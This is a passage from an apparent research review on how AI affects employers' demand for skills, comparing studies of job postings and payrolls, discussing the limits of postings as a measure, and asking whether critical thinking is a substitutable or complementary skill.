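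The rise may also have other causes. The three examples of occupations with high potential for augmentation are microbiologists, financial analysts and clinical neuropsychologists, and an ageing population would probably need more neuropsychologists with or without AI. Zakerinia and colleagues also found more requests for AI-related skills, such as prompt writing, in augmentation-prone occupations, but these requests are weak evidence about demand for the older skills in the same jobs.

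### Changes within a job

Employers can change what they want from a job without advertising it any less often. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development*, a study of Chinese firms, contains an equation that separates this from a change in the number of jobs:

w_k = Σⱼ (πⱼ × φⱼₖ)

Here w_k is the weight of skill k across all of a firm's postings, πⱼ is the share of those postings that are for job j, and φⱼₖ is the weight of skill k in job j.

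Consider a firm that advertises for equal numbers of clerks and analysts. Record-keeping makes up 60% of a clerk's skills and 10% of an analyst's, so its overall weight in the firm's postings is 35%. If clerks drop to 30% of the postings, the weight falls to 25%, and there are fewer openings for clerks. The weight would also fall to 25% if the firm kept hiring both equally but record-keeping shrank to 45% of a clerk's skills and 5% of an analyst's. Clerks would have as many openings as before but do different work. Liu and colleagues count postings by occupation, so they would detect only the loss of clerks' jobs.

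In *Beyond the Binary*, Sigelman, Francis and colleagues (2026) at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, used millions of job postings to compare skills exposed to automation or augmentation with a baseline group. Automation-exposed skills were 16% more likely than baseline skills to fall in demand, and augmentation-exposed skills were 7% more likely to rise in demand.

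These figures measure how often demand fell or rose, not by how much. If demand fell for half of the baseline skills, a 16% higher chance would mean that it fell for 58% of the automation-exposed skills and held steady or rose for the other 42%. If demand rose for half of the baseline skills, it would rise for 53.5% of the augmentation-exposed skills. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce either difference (p < 0.0001), but a single skill's label is a poor guide to what will happen to demand for it.

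In a related project, the Burning Glass Institute (2026) scored more than 500 skills for 52 technology job titles, with separate scores for automation and augmentation. A skill can therefore score high on both, which a single label of "substitutable" or "complementary" would hide.

Sigelman and colleagues also found that the jobs with the most automation had the most augmentation. HCL Review's *Beyond Replacement or Enhancement* reports a correlation of 0.87 between the two across occupations. Their example is project managers, whose work changes while the job survives. The correlation may partly reflect how much of a job people do at a computer, since software can take over or assist with more of an accountant's day than a roofer's. Even so, it is a problem for any study that classifies a whole occupation as either automated or augmented.

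*Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026) makes a similar distinction in about 67 million job postings on two Chinese recruitment platforms from 2019 to 2024. It uses software to measure how closely the text of AI patents resembles descriptions of occupational tasks. It counts resemblance to routine tasks as exposure to displacement and resemblance to non-routine tasks as exposure to augmentation. It then follows each firm over time and accounts for changes that affected the firm's whole city in a given year.

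As expected, firms with more displacement exposure asked for a smaller share of routine cognitive skills, and firms with more augmentation exposure asked for a larger share of non-routine analytical skills. However, the displacement and augmentation labels depend on the old routine-task rule, so a patent for software that drafts legal arguments would count as augmentation. The patents also show what AI could do rather than what the firms used.

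The Chinese study also found that where either kind of exposure was higher, employers wanted a wider range of skills but gave each less importance. Skill shares don't show this change, which was concentrated in small firms whose jobs were easy to enter. In American occupations, Cantarella and colleagues found higher proficiency in a narrower range of skills. The two studies measure skills differently, so it isn't clear whether the results differ because of the country or the method.

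### Studies that find little or no loss

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs. They presented *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Like Liu and colleagues, they used Lightcast postings, covering February 2021 to February 2025.

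They measured each occupation's exposure with the β score of Eloundou and colleagues, which counts tasks that a language model could speed up. To make the results easier to read, they used their own survey to convert exposure into predicted adoption, the share of workers in an occupation expected to use generative AI at work. A 10-percentage-point difference in predicted adoption corresponds to about 30 points of exposure, such as the gap between occupations with β scores of 20% and 50%.

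For every 10 points of predicted adoption, postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, with a standard error of 2.7, so the true effect could be zero. A fall of more than about 8% is unlikely given the data. Workers' monthly chance of going from a job into unemployment, usually about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points, which was also not significant. The data are consistent with a rise of up to 0.37 points, about a third of the usual rate. The results are evidence against mass displacement, but they don't rule out losses large enough for the affected workers to notice.

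Hartley and colleagues got a different answer when they replaced β with the observed exposure score of Massenkoff and McCrory, which draws on records of how people use Claude. Postings then fell by a statistically significant 11% for every 10 points of predicted adoption. Hartley and colleagues distrust the result because firms under pressure to cut labour costs may be the quickest to adopt AI, in which case falling demand would cause the use of AI. Their worry is reasonable, but the observed score also gives automated tasks twice the weight of augmented ones, so it measures substitution more closely than β does. The 11% fall could reflect either substitution or reverse causation, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

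Hartley and colleagues' survey of about 25,000 American workers shows that workers fear more job losses than have occurred. The average worker put the chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Among people who used it at work, 49% of the less fearful half used it for writing, compared with 34% of the more fearful half. For programming, the shares were 13% and 17%. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a help when they use it for drafting, but as a rival when it does the core of their job. Most people who draft with AI are probably not professional writers, which would explain why they worry so little even though demand for freelance writing has fallen.

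Some researchers compare firms instead of occupations. In *AI adoption and firm demand for workers and skills*, Mason, Chen and Evans (2025) tracked the job postings of 4,395 Australian firms from 2016 to 2023. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if any of its postings between 2016 and 2019 asked for AI skills. Job postings, and the number of skills in them, grew slightly faster at adopters than at other firms of similar size, location and industry. Demand for AI-exposed occupations was lower than for other occupations only at firms that had not adopted AI.

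Earlier studies of firms disagreed. Mason and colleagues recount that Daron Acemoglu and co-authors found in 2022 that firms posted fewer jobs for non-AI workers after adopting AI, while Babina and co-authors found that firms with more AI specialists grew faster. Hiring AI specialists might have masked losses among other workers, so Mason and colleagues looked at occupations that did not require AI skills and still found no losses in the adopting firms.

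Mason and colleagues' data are a weak test of generative AI's effects, however. Every adopter had advertised for AI skills by the end of 2019, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the postings end only 13 months after it. The researchers could identify the employer in only 25% of postings. Language models can do little of the work of machine operators and drivers, who account for 33% of the postings in that sample but 6% of Australian workers. The researchers add that they can't tell whether the adopting firms were growing or replacing staff with people who had newer skills.

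### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs.

| Researchers | Data | What they compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teutloff and colleagues | Freelance postings, 2021–2023 | Skill clusters that AI replaces, helps or leaves alone | −24% for substitutable clusters, no significant change for complementary ones |
| Liu and colleagues | American postings, 2018–2025 | Occupations with similar exposure but different vulnerability | −12% for the more vulnerable |
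| Zakerinia and colleagues | American postings, 2019–2025 | Automation-prone and augmentation-prone occupations | −13% and +20% |
| Sigelman and colleagues | Millions of American postings | Exposed skills and baseline skills | 16% more likely to lose demand if automated, 7% more likely to gain it if augmented |
| *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* | Chinese postings, 2019–2024 | The same firms at different levels of exposure | Smaller routine share, larger analytical share |
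| Hartley and colleagues | American postings, 2021–2025 | Occupations with more and less exposure | No significant change |
| Mason and colleagues | Australian postings, 2016–2023 | Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not | Slightly faster growth in adopting firms |

The most important difference is probably whether the researchers separate substitution from help before they measure demand. Suppose automation-prone and augmentation-prone occupations each had 100 postings, and these changed by the percentages Zakerinia and colleagues found. The first group would now have 87 postings and the second 120, a combined rise of 3.5%. A researcher who knew only that both groups were exposed would conclude that AI had almost no effect. The papers by Hartley and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues may therefore both be right about the American labour market, because one compares more exposed occupations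 with less exposed ones and the other compares occupations at the same level of exposure.

The separation also introduces a risk that exposure scores avoid. Judging which occupations AI will replace requires more guesswork than judging which it could affect, and someone making that judgement in 2024 or 2025 may already know which occupations are struggling. The main argument for the design that Hartley and colleagues chose is that the β scores date from early 2023, before most employers had adopted language models.

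Broad categories can hide losses too. Hartley and colleagues used 85 occupation groups, the finest level in their extract of the Lightcast data. One such group in the official American classification contains translators, technical writers, editors, public relations specialists and news reporters. If employers advertise for fewer translators and more public relations specialists, the group's total may not change. Teutloff and colleagues used 116 clusters for freelance work alone, so they could detect a fall in demand for "about us" pages that such a broad group would hide.

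The period a study covers matters because the effect seems to grow. Liu and colleagues found a gap three times as large in the third year as in the first. Hartley and colleagues' postings stop 27 months after the release, so their average mostly reflects the early period. Mason and colleagues' data cover hardly any of the relevant period.

The starting point also matters, because employers advertised unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022, as economies recovered from the pandemic, and technology firms then cut back. Postings for programmers and other highly exposed workers would probably have fallen in 2023 even without ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. Adjusted figures suggest that some of these declines may have begun earlier. An immediate fall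 is hard to attribute to ChatGPT in any case, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

Comparisons between firms can show growth at firms that adopt AI even if total demand for a skill has fallen. A firm that uses AI well can cut its prices, win customers from its competitors and hire more people, while the competitors hire fewer. Mason and colleagues would record this as growth in the adopting firm, and it fits their finding that exposed occupations did worse in firms that had not adopted AI.

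The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, who found that American sectors more exposed to AI gained employment up to 2024. But a sector can add jobs overall while its employers ask less often for particular skills, such as editing or record-keeping, just as the translation agency described earlier hired fewer drafters and more checkers.

### A check against payrolls

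Job postings show what employers say they want, so payroll records are a useful check on them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. The August 2026 version includes data up to June 2026, a year beyond the latest American postings in the table.

The paper finds no widespread job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This gap has widened steadily since the paper's first version in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Like the figures from Liu and colleagues, the 19% is relative, so part of it may come from growth in the less exposed occupations.

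The payroll results support the finding that employers want fewer new people for some exposed work, though they measure employment, not skills. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell where AI mostly automates work but not where it mostly augments it, as the distinction between substitutable and complementary work would predict.

A fall in postings can have little effect on total employment, because postings mostly concern new hires. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 clerks leave every year and the office normally replaces them all. If it advertises 12% fewer vacancies, it hires 17 or 18 people and ends the year with about 98 clerks. It dismisses nobody, which would be consistent with the data that Hartley and colleagues used, where layoffs don't clearly rise. The two or three people it didn't hire would most likely have been young, since young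 workers are more often looking for a first job.

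## How well do job postings measure the demand for a skill?

Researchers who count skills in job postings treat each mention as a sign of demand. This works if online postings resemble the jobs employers fill, if employers list the skills they need, and if they list them because the work requires them rather than because many people are applying. None of these conditions is fully met. Errors that stay constant have little effect on a before-and-after comparison, so the errors that matter most are those that change while AI is spreading.

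### Which jobs appear online

The economist Marissa Hashizume compared 11.5 million expired postings from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), an American database of job postings, with about 184 million job changes in an official household survey for 2025. For most of the 22 major occupational groups, the share of postings was within two percentage points of the share of job changes, according to LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*. But healthcare professionals and technicians accounted for 14% of postings and 5% of job changes, computing for 7% of postings and 4% of job changes, and construction for 2% of postings and 6% of job changes.

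Differences in how employers recruit can distort estimates of demand for a skill based on job postings. Hospitals recruit heavily online, and a software company may advertise one remote job in dozens of states, while builders often hire through subcontractors, union halls and personal contacts. Suppose 60% of healthcare postings and 20% of all others ask for teamwork. If healthcare makes up 14% of postings, about 26% of all postings ask for teamwork. If healthcare were instead weighted by its 5% share of job changes, the figure would be 22%. That difference of nearly four points is as large as some of the effects researchers look for.

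Lightcast seems to measure the total number of vacancies much better than the mix of jobs. It reports that since 2013 its count of American jobs has averaged 99.1% of the official count of vacancies, but adds that construction, food preparation and the arts may be under-represented. The total can still match if other occupations are over-represented. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD working paper, compares Lightcast data with official vacancy data in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. The match is considerably better across regions than across occupations or industries, which is a problem for studies of AI because most of them compare occupations.

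A bias in job postings matters less for measuring changes in demand if it stays constant. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used postings from Burning Glass Technologies (now part of Lightcast). Computing jobs' share of these postings was more than four times their share of employment. But the over-representation of each occupation hardly changed between 2007 and each year from 2010 to 2015, and where it did change, the postings mostly moved closer to the official figures.

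Researchers who pool postings from several sources can't assume that the mix of sources stays the same over time. In *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) combined twelve collections of postings, including humanitarian vacancies, a general American sample from 2019 and several sets of only AI or data jobs. They report a sharp rise in mentions of AI skills after 2021. If the AI collections come mostly from later years, the rise would appear even if no employer had changed its requirements.

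Postings also don't correspond one-to-one with vacancies. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) cites Hashizume's finding that a quarter of NLx postings stay up for more than 90 days and a tenth for more than 180. An older estimate from official data is that the average vacancy lasts 14 to 25 days. Some employers keep one advertisement open to fill a steady stream of vacancies, and others may not be hiring at all. A count of new postings would include only one from a hospital that hires 30 nurses a year through a permanent advertisement, but two from a clinic that advertises two jobs separately.

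Job postings miss demand that firms meet without advertising. A firm that needs its 50 accountants to check an AI system's work can train them, promote one to supervise the rest, or hire someone an employee recommends, and none of these would show up in postings as new demand for checking. If firms meet new needs mainly by retraining, postings will understate the demand for complementary skills, especially at firms that train the most.

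### What employers write and what they leave out

Employers rarely mention skills they expect every applicant to have. An advertisement for a lawyer, for example, seldom asks for the ability to read. As a skill becomes universal, employers can mention it less often even though the work depends on it as much as ever. This may already be true of basic computer skills, and it could become true of using chatbots.

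Stock phrases cause the opposite error. A manager who copies last year's advertisement may ask for "excellent communication skills" without thinking about them, and the posting counts as much as one from an employer who tests for them at interview. Popa and colleagues deleted standard expressions such as "Equal Opportunity Employer" before counting skills. That is easy for phrases that name no skill, but software can't distinguish a habitual request for teamwork from a sincere one. This problem probably affects broad labels such as critical thinking the most.

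Job postings have also become more detailed. Hershbein and Kahn found that 73% listed at least one specific skill in 2007, compared with 91% in 2010–2015. They therefore measured requests for cognitive skills only among postings that listed some skill. The share requesting them rose from 22% to 34%. Among all postings, it would have risen from about 16% to 31%. Their method adjusts for employers who started listing skills, but not for those who already listed some and now list more.

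Employers may also list more skills because they have learned to describe the job better. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, using 14 million postings from Chinese listed firms between 2018 and 2022. A keyword search gives three labels to a posting that asks for "proficiency in Python and R for data analysis" but only one to a posting that asks for proficiency in "relevant software" for the same purpose, although the two jobs may need the same skills. Chen and colleagues instead trained a language model to match each sentence with the skills it implies, using a European list of 13,939 skills.

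Chen and colleagues measured each firm's AI capability by its stock of AI patents and followed firms over time. A firm with about 150 more patents, one standard deviation, listed roughly 3% more skills in its postings. The increase appeared both in skills that official descriptions already associated with the occupation and in skills that they didn't. Firms with more AI patents also described a given job more consistently from one posting to the next and used fewer vague expressions, such as "familiar with". The researchers conclude that AI helps firms understand and state what they need. These firms also asked more often for skills that official descriptions didn't add to the occupation until 2022, which suggests that some of the additional skills reflected real changes in the work.

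The evidence for the clearer wording is more convincing than the evidence for the 3% figure. Chen and colleagues add up the skills across all of a firm's postings for an occupation, so a firm that advertises more jobs will appear to list more skills. They control for the average length of a posting but don't list the number of postings as a control. To show that AI is the cause, they use differences in how lenient patent examiners are. But they count patent applications whether or not an examiner approved them, so it isn't clear why leniency should change the count much. Their measure also identifies firms that invent AI rather than firms that use it in recruitment.

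Even with these problems, the study gives reason to doubt that a longer list of skills in a posting means more skilled work. It offers another explanation for the earlier finding that Chinese firms more exposed to AI asked for a wider range of skills. It may also explain why the Oxford result for complementary skills is so sensitive to controls for the number of skills listed.

Chatbots may have had a different effect since late 2022, after these data end. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton, in which employers who received an AI-written draft of a job posting posted more jobs but described them less informatively. If many employers now draft advertisements this way, the number of postings and the skills they list could change even if the work does not. These changes would fall in almost the same period in which researchers look for AI's effects on demand.

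### When applicants are plentiful

Employers can be choosier in a recession. If 200 people apply for a clerical job instead of 20, asking for a degree is an easy way to reduce the number of applicants to consider. Requirements then rise although the work is the same, and a researcher who counts them sees what looks like rising demand for skill.

In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) found this pattern in American postings around the 2007–2009 recession. In a working-paper version, Modestino and colleagues followed 74 middle-skill occupations, such as sales representatives and medical assistants, in each state in 2007, 2010 and 2012. When local unemployment was one percentage point higher, the share of postings asking for a bachelor's degree was 0.5 points higher, and the share asking for at least two years' experience was 0.8 points higher.

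Unemployment can rise because employers' own needs change. To test whether employers ask for more skill when workers are plentiful, economists therefore looked for an increase in the number of workers that employers had not caused. Between 2009 and 2012, 150,000 to 250,000 veterans a year returned to the civilian workforce as American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan. Employers raised their requirements for logisticians, a job many veterans do. Requirements did not rise in the same way for occupational therapy assistants, few of whom are veterans.

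Requirements also fell when workers became scarcer. *Downskilling* (2016), by the same three economists, found that when the shale gas boom drew workers away from other local industries, employers in those industries lowered their requirements. Across 82.5 million postings from 2010 to 2014, it also found that a fall of one percentage point in unemployment went with a fall of about 0.27 percentage points in the share of postings that required a degree.

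Hershbein and Kahn studied the same recession and concluded that technology was the main cause of the rise in skill requirements. They compared 381 metropolitan areas, using nearly 100 million postings from 2007 and 2010–2015. They measured how hard the recession hit each area using its earlier mix of industries and how those industries fared nationally. By 2010, the share of postings with an education requirement had risen 5.4 percentage points more in a hard-hit area (the 90th percentile) than in a lightly hit one (the 10th). The difference was 5.0 points for experience and about 2 points each for cognitive and computer skills.

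By 2015, 76% of the difference in education requirements and 85% of the difference in experience requirements remained. Both should have faded as unemployment fell if employers had only been taking advantage of a surplus of applicants. Firms that had raised their requirements also bought more computers and other equipment. Hershbein and Kahn infer that the recession pushed firms to reorganise their work around new technology. They discount the evidence of falling requirements, which they attribute largely to a dip in 2012, an unusual year in the data.

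The two accounts are closer than that exchange suggests. In the published version of *Upskilling*, the rise in the number of unemployed workers explains 18% to 25% of the increase in requirements during the recession. When Hershbein and Kahn controlled for the local supply of workers at each level of education, their estimates for education and experience fell by a tenth to a fifth. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases the supply of workers leaves most of the increase unexplained. *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession* provides similar evidence. The share of vacancies that required a degree rose by more than 60% between 2007 and 2019, mostly while workers were becoming scarcer, although longer advertisements may account for part of the rise.

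Studies of AI face the same difficulty. Hershbein and Kahn's cognitive category includes any skill with "thinking" or "solving" in its name, so it overlaps with the analytical skills that the Oxford researchers call complementary, and a researcher could mistake the effect of a slowdown for the effect of AI. A one-point change in national unemployment shifts requirements too little to explain large differences, but the number of applicants in a single occupation can change much more. If technology firms lay off programmers, other employers can ask for more experienced ones whether or not they use AI.

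### Advertised pay

Pay could help to settle such cases, but many employers don't state it, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 jobs require a skill. Half pay $70,000 but don't state it because the employers prefer to negotiate, and half pay $50,000 and state it. If similar jobs without the skill pay $50,000, the true premium is 20%, but the postings show none. The set of employers who state pay also changes over time. Colorado began to require pay ranges in postings in 2021, and California and Washington followed in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

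Advertised pay may also differ from what the worker earns, because many postings give a wide range and applicants negotiate within it. Researchers can check this only where they can link a posting to the person who got the job. *The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads* (2024) does so for Norway, where the public employment agency's vacancy records identify the employer and can be linked to administrative data on firms and their workers.

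Salary is only part of what employers offer. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, examined about ten million American postings from 2018 to 2025 and found that those asking for AI skills were more likely to advertise remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. Before generative AI, small and medium-sized firms offered benefits partly in place of higher pay more often than large firms did, so a study of salaries alone would have underestimated what they were willing to give for AI skills. That difference has since narrowed, so the size of the error has probably changed too.

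### Why a count cannot identify demand

Even a perfect count of postings would not show why the number changed. Suppose employers re-advertise every editing job each year, so that postings equal jobs. At an hourly wage of w dollars, employers want 200 − 4w editors, and 4w people are willing to do the work. The two numbers are equal at a wage of $25, when 100 editors have jobs. The table shows what happens if, at any given wage, employers want 40 fewer editors because of AI, 40 fewer people offer to edit, or both.

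| Change | Hourly wage | Postings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 | 100 |
| Employers want 40 fewer editors | $20 | 80 |
| 40 fewer people offer to edit | $30 | 80 |
| Both | $25 | 60 |

Postings fall to 80 whether employers want fewer editors or editors become scarce, so only the wage distinguishes the two cases. If postings and pay both fall, demand must have fallen, because employers would otherwise have hired more editors at the lower wage. If postings fall and pay rises, supply must have fallen, although demand may have fallen as well. If postings fall and pay stays the same, as in the last row, both supply and demand have fallen.

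Scarcity can also hide the change completely. If editors become hard to find and employers have to advertise each job 1.25 times on average, the 80 jobs produce 100 postings, and the count stays the same.

The freelance study described earlier therefore has an advantage over a simple count of postings, because it also tracked applicants and clients' budgets, and both were consistent with a fall in demand. Few studies of ordinary job postings have data on applicants. Research on returning veterans separates supply from demand in another way, because their return changed the supply of workers for reasons unrelated to employers' technology.

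### The defence of postings and how researchers check them

Job postings are useful only if employers write them with some care, and there is good evidence that most do. Deming and Kahn found that the skills listed in postings help explain differences in pay and firm performance that standard labour-market data leave unexplained. Hershbein and Kahn found that occupations whose postings ask for more education employ more educated workers, and the same holds across cities. They also found modest wage growth in official pay statistics for the clerical and sales occupations where requirements had risen most. These patterns would be unlikely if employers were only repeating habitual phrases.

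The most common check is to compare postings with official data. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) reports that postings on the job site Indeed largely agree with government figures on vacancies, new hires and wages. Like the Lightcast figures, this finding comes from a company with an interest in the answer. Independent checks are harder in countries whose vacancy statistics are out of date or lack detail, a problem that *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?* identifies in its study of ten European countries.

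Researchers can also correct a known imbalance by weighting. To match Hashizume's figures, they would count each healthcare posting as about a third and each construction posting as three. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) describes similar weighting of a British dataset that covers 40% of the vacancies in the official survey. Weighting assumes that the construction jobs on job boards resemble those that builders fill by word of mouth, but they probably differ, because a large contractor with a personnel department is more likely to advertise and to list formal skills.

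The strictest common method uses fixed effects for each combination of firm and job title. For example, researchers compare a publisher's advertisements for marketing assistants in 2024 with its advertisements for the same job title in 2021. This removes lasting differences between jobs and between firms, such as a firm's habit of writing long advertisements. But it requires the employer's name, which was missing from 40% of the postings in Hershbein and Kahn's data. It also doesn't remove the effect of the business cycle. Modestino and colleagues found that requirements rose and fell with unemployment even within the same firm and job title.

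Fixed-effects comparisons also leave out jobs that disappear, which matters for substitutable skills. If the publisher stops advertising for copy editors after adopting AI, there is no later posting to compare with the earlier ones, so the job drops out of the comparison. The method can show that the remaining jobs require less editing, but researchers need to count the jobs that disappeared separately.

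## Which group does critical thinking belong to?

Researchers disagree about whether AI replaces critical thinking or makes it more valuable, partly because they use the term for different abilities. Job postings measure demand least reliably for skills with broad names, and "critical thinking" is one of the broadest.

### What the term covers

O\*NET's definition of critical thinking is fairly narrow and covers only the use of logic to weigh competing solutions or conclusions, but the examples on its level scale require more. The level 57 example involves choosing a response to customer complaints as well as evaluating them, and the level 85 example involves writing a legal brief. O\*NET has separate skills for decision-making and writing, so an analyst who follows the examples may rate a mixture of those two skills and critical thinking.

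In everyday speech, critical thinking also includes solving hard problems and noticing that something has gone wrong. O\*NET counts these as separate skills, and Pew Research Center put them in different families when it sorted O\*NET's 35 skills. It placed critical thinking and decision-making in the fundamental family, complex problem-solving in the analytical family, monitoring in the social family, and quality control analysis in the mechanical family.

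Employment and Social Development Canada, a government department, defines critical thinking in almost the same words as O\*NET but lists it as an analytical skill. Pew's share of the most exposed workers was 59% for the fundamental family, which includes critical thinking, and 48% for the analytical family. If Pew had used the Canadian grouping, the figure for the family containing critical thinking would have been closer to 48%, although moving one skill would also have changed both families a little.

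The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, also defines *analytical thinking* much as O\*NET defines critical thinking, but it includes developing the alternatives as well as judging them. The Oxford researchers treat the two terms as near-synonyms by putting the label "Critical Thinking" in their analytical thinking cluster.

Colleges often define the skill more broadly. Hostos Community College's *Critical Thinking* uses the definition from NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, which describes critical thinking as identifying and responding to needs through logical analysis and an understanding of the situation. NACE's sample behaviours include summarising data accurately, explaining decisions to others and multi-tasking in a fast-paced environment. The Oxford study classes summarising as substitutable, so critical thinking as NACE defines it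 includes a skill from the other group. California State University, Northridge includes attitudes in its definition, such as admitting that one lacks information and suspending judgement until the facts are in.

Education researchers often use a scheme that Benjamin Bloom and colleagues developed to classify what students learn. It has six parts: recalling, understanding, applying, analysing, combining and evaluating ideas. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) use it to define critical thinking in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of office and professional workers. They acknowledge that other scholars define critical thinking differently, and they chose Bloom's scheme partly because it is simple enough for a questionnaire. One rival framework has eight elements of thought, ten intellectual standards and eight intellectual virtues. Under Bloom's scheme, a search engine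 that saves a worker from remembering a fact has taken over a small part of critical thinking, but under O\*NET's definition it has not.

Lightcast has a label for critical thinking, but it can't know which of these meanings an employer intended. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company takes its labels from terms common in résumés, professional profiles and job postings, and borrows most of its descriptions from Wikipedia. The *FAQs* also describe a separate type of label for certifications, which refer to a standard that an institution has set. Employers who ask for a nursing licence know fairly precisely what the applicant will have, but when they ask for critical thinking they may mean anything from spotting a bad argument to working without supervision.

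### One general ability or many

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether critical thinking is a single ability. The philosopher Robert Ennis defined it as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do. He argued that some of its principles, such as being wary of a source with a conflict of interest, apply in every subject. Someone who learns this principle in a history class can, with some practice, use it when buying a car.

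John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that thinking is always about something, so a general skill of thinking makes no more sense than a general skill of doing things. Fields also differ in what counts as a good reason. Mathematicians look for proofs and historians look for documents, so a person can think critically in one field and be credulous in another.

The psychologist Daniel Willingham reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007). In one, students had to work out how a treasure hunter with a torch and a bag could find the way back out of a cave. About 75% of American students thought of leaving a trail of sand, but only 25% of Chinese students did. The experimenters thought this was because the Americans had grown up with the story of Hansel and Gretel. Willingham accepts that people can learn general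 strategies, such as looking at an issue from several sides, but argues that a person who knows little about the issue won't know what the other sides are.

Ennis accepted that people need subject knowledge to think well but denied that this rules out general principles. The evidence from teaching supports a position between the two. Philip Abrami and co-authors (2008) combined the results of 117 studies and found that critical thinking improved most in courses that taught general principles and also applied them within a subject. It improved least in courses that taught only the subject in the hope that critical thinking would follow.

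If critical thinking is a general skill, an AI system that learns to do it well in one field should soon do it well in others, and the skill would lose value across the economy at about the same time. If it depends on knowledge, people keep an advantage wherever they have information the system lacks. Language models are trained on far more published law and medicine than any person has read, so that advantage would usually come from unpublished facts, such as what a client said on the phone last week. However, theories about human minds may not apply to machines, whose abilities may be organised differently.

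People who advise schools tend to conclude that knowledge matters more than before. THE Journal's *Report Explores How AI Is Reshaping Foundational Workforce Skills* summarises an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and aiEDU, an organisation that promotes AI education. Matt Sigelman, the institute's president, says that writing, mathematical reasoning and research are becoming harder to master because students must learn to direct and challenge what AI produces. On this view, subject knowledge complements AI, and critical thinking is the means of using that knowledge. This is a plausible account of what good work with AI requires, but it doesn't establish that employers pay for these skills.

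### What each study measured

Eloundou and colleagues found that, holding other skills constant, occupations that rely more on critical thinking are less exposed to language models. Pew's 59% seems to contradict this, but both can be right because most jobs that need critical thinking also need a lot of reading and writing, which language models do well.

Suppose 100 workers have jobs that rely on critical thinking and 100 have jobs that don't. The table gives invented figures for how exposed each group is.

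| | Jobs with much writing | Jobs with little writing | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on critical thinking | 80 workers, 60% exposed | 20 workers, 10% exposed | 50% |
| Do not rely on it | 20 workers, 70% exposed | 80 workers, 20% exposed | 30% |

Jobs with critical thinking are 20 percentage points more exposed on average, but 10 points less exposed when compared only with jobs that involve similar amounts of writing. The first comparison is more useful to a worker who wants to know whether a job is likely to change, while the second comes closer to isolating critical thinking.

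Pew also reported results only for whole families of skills. The fundamental family contains writing, speaking and reading comprehension as well as critical thinking, so the 59% may reflect those other skills more than critical thinking.

Handa and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to measuring what a machine can do. Critical thinking was among the skills Claude displayed most often in their sample of conversations. But they recorded only whether a skill appeared in a reply, not whether Claude exercised it at an expert level. A reply that compares two holiday destinations displays critical thinking under O\*NET's definition, but employers would not pay much for it.

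Mäkelä and colleagues found that employers' requests for complementary skills as a group became more common in both AI and non-AI postings between 2018 and 2024. Some of the rise may therefore have causes unrelated to AI, such as longer advertisements.

| Researchers | What they measured | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Exposure of jobs that rely on critical thinking, with other skills held constant | Lower exposure | AI can speed up less of this work |
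| Pew Research Center | Skill families that matter most in highly exposed jobs | 59% of these workers rely most on the fundamental family | The jobs will change, for better or worse |
| Handa and colleagues | Skills that Claude displayed | Among the most common | AI can do some of the work |
| Mäkelä and colleagues | Skills that employers requested | Analytical thinking more common in AI roles, with no detectable pay premium | Complementary by demand, unclear by pay |

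Only the Oxford study measures demand and pay, which define the two groups. The other three concern what machines can do or which jobs they might affect. Employers can want more critical thinking from people even when a machine is good at it, for example if each of the machine's conclusions leaves somebody with a decision to make.

### What workers report

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information), recruited through the research website Prolific, about what they still do themselves when they use AI. The workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically and rated, on a five-point scale, how much more or less effort each of Bloom's six activities took than it would have without AI.

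Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a given task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, and reported that doing so took less effort. Workers with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to report thinking critically and reported more effort, particularly in evaluating and applying the AI's answers. These associations held after the researchers accounted for other features of the task and the worker.

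Workers also spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. When AI wrote a text, they spent their time adapting it to their needs. Lee and colleagues describe this as a move from doing the task to overseeing it. But on routine or low-stakes tasks, many workers relied on the AI without checking its work. They gave reasons such as time pressure, or said that checking wasn't part of their job. Some found it hard to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field, as Willingham's account would predict.

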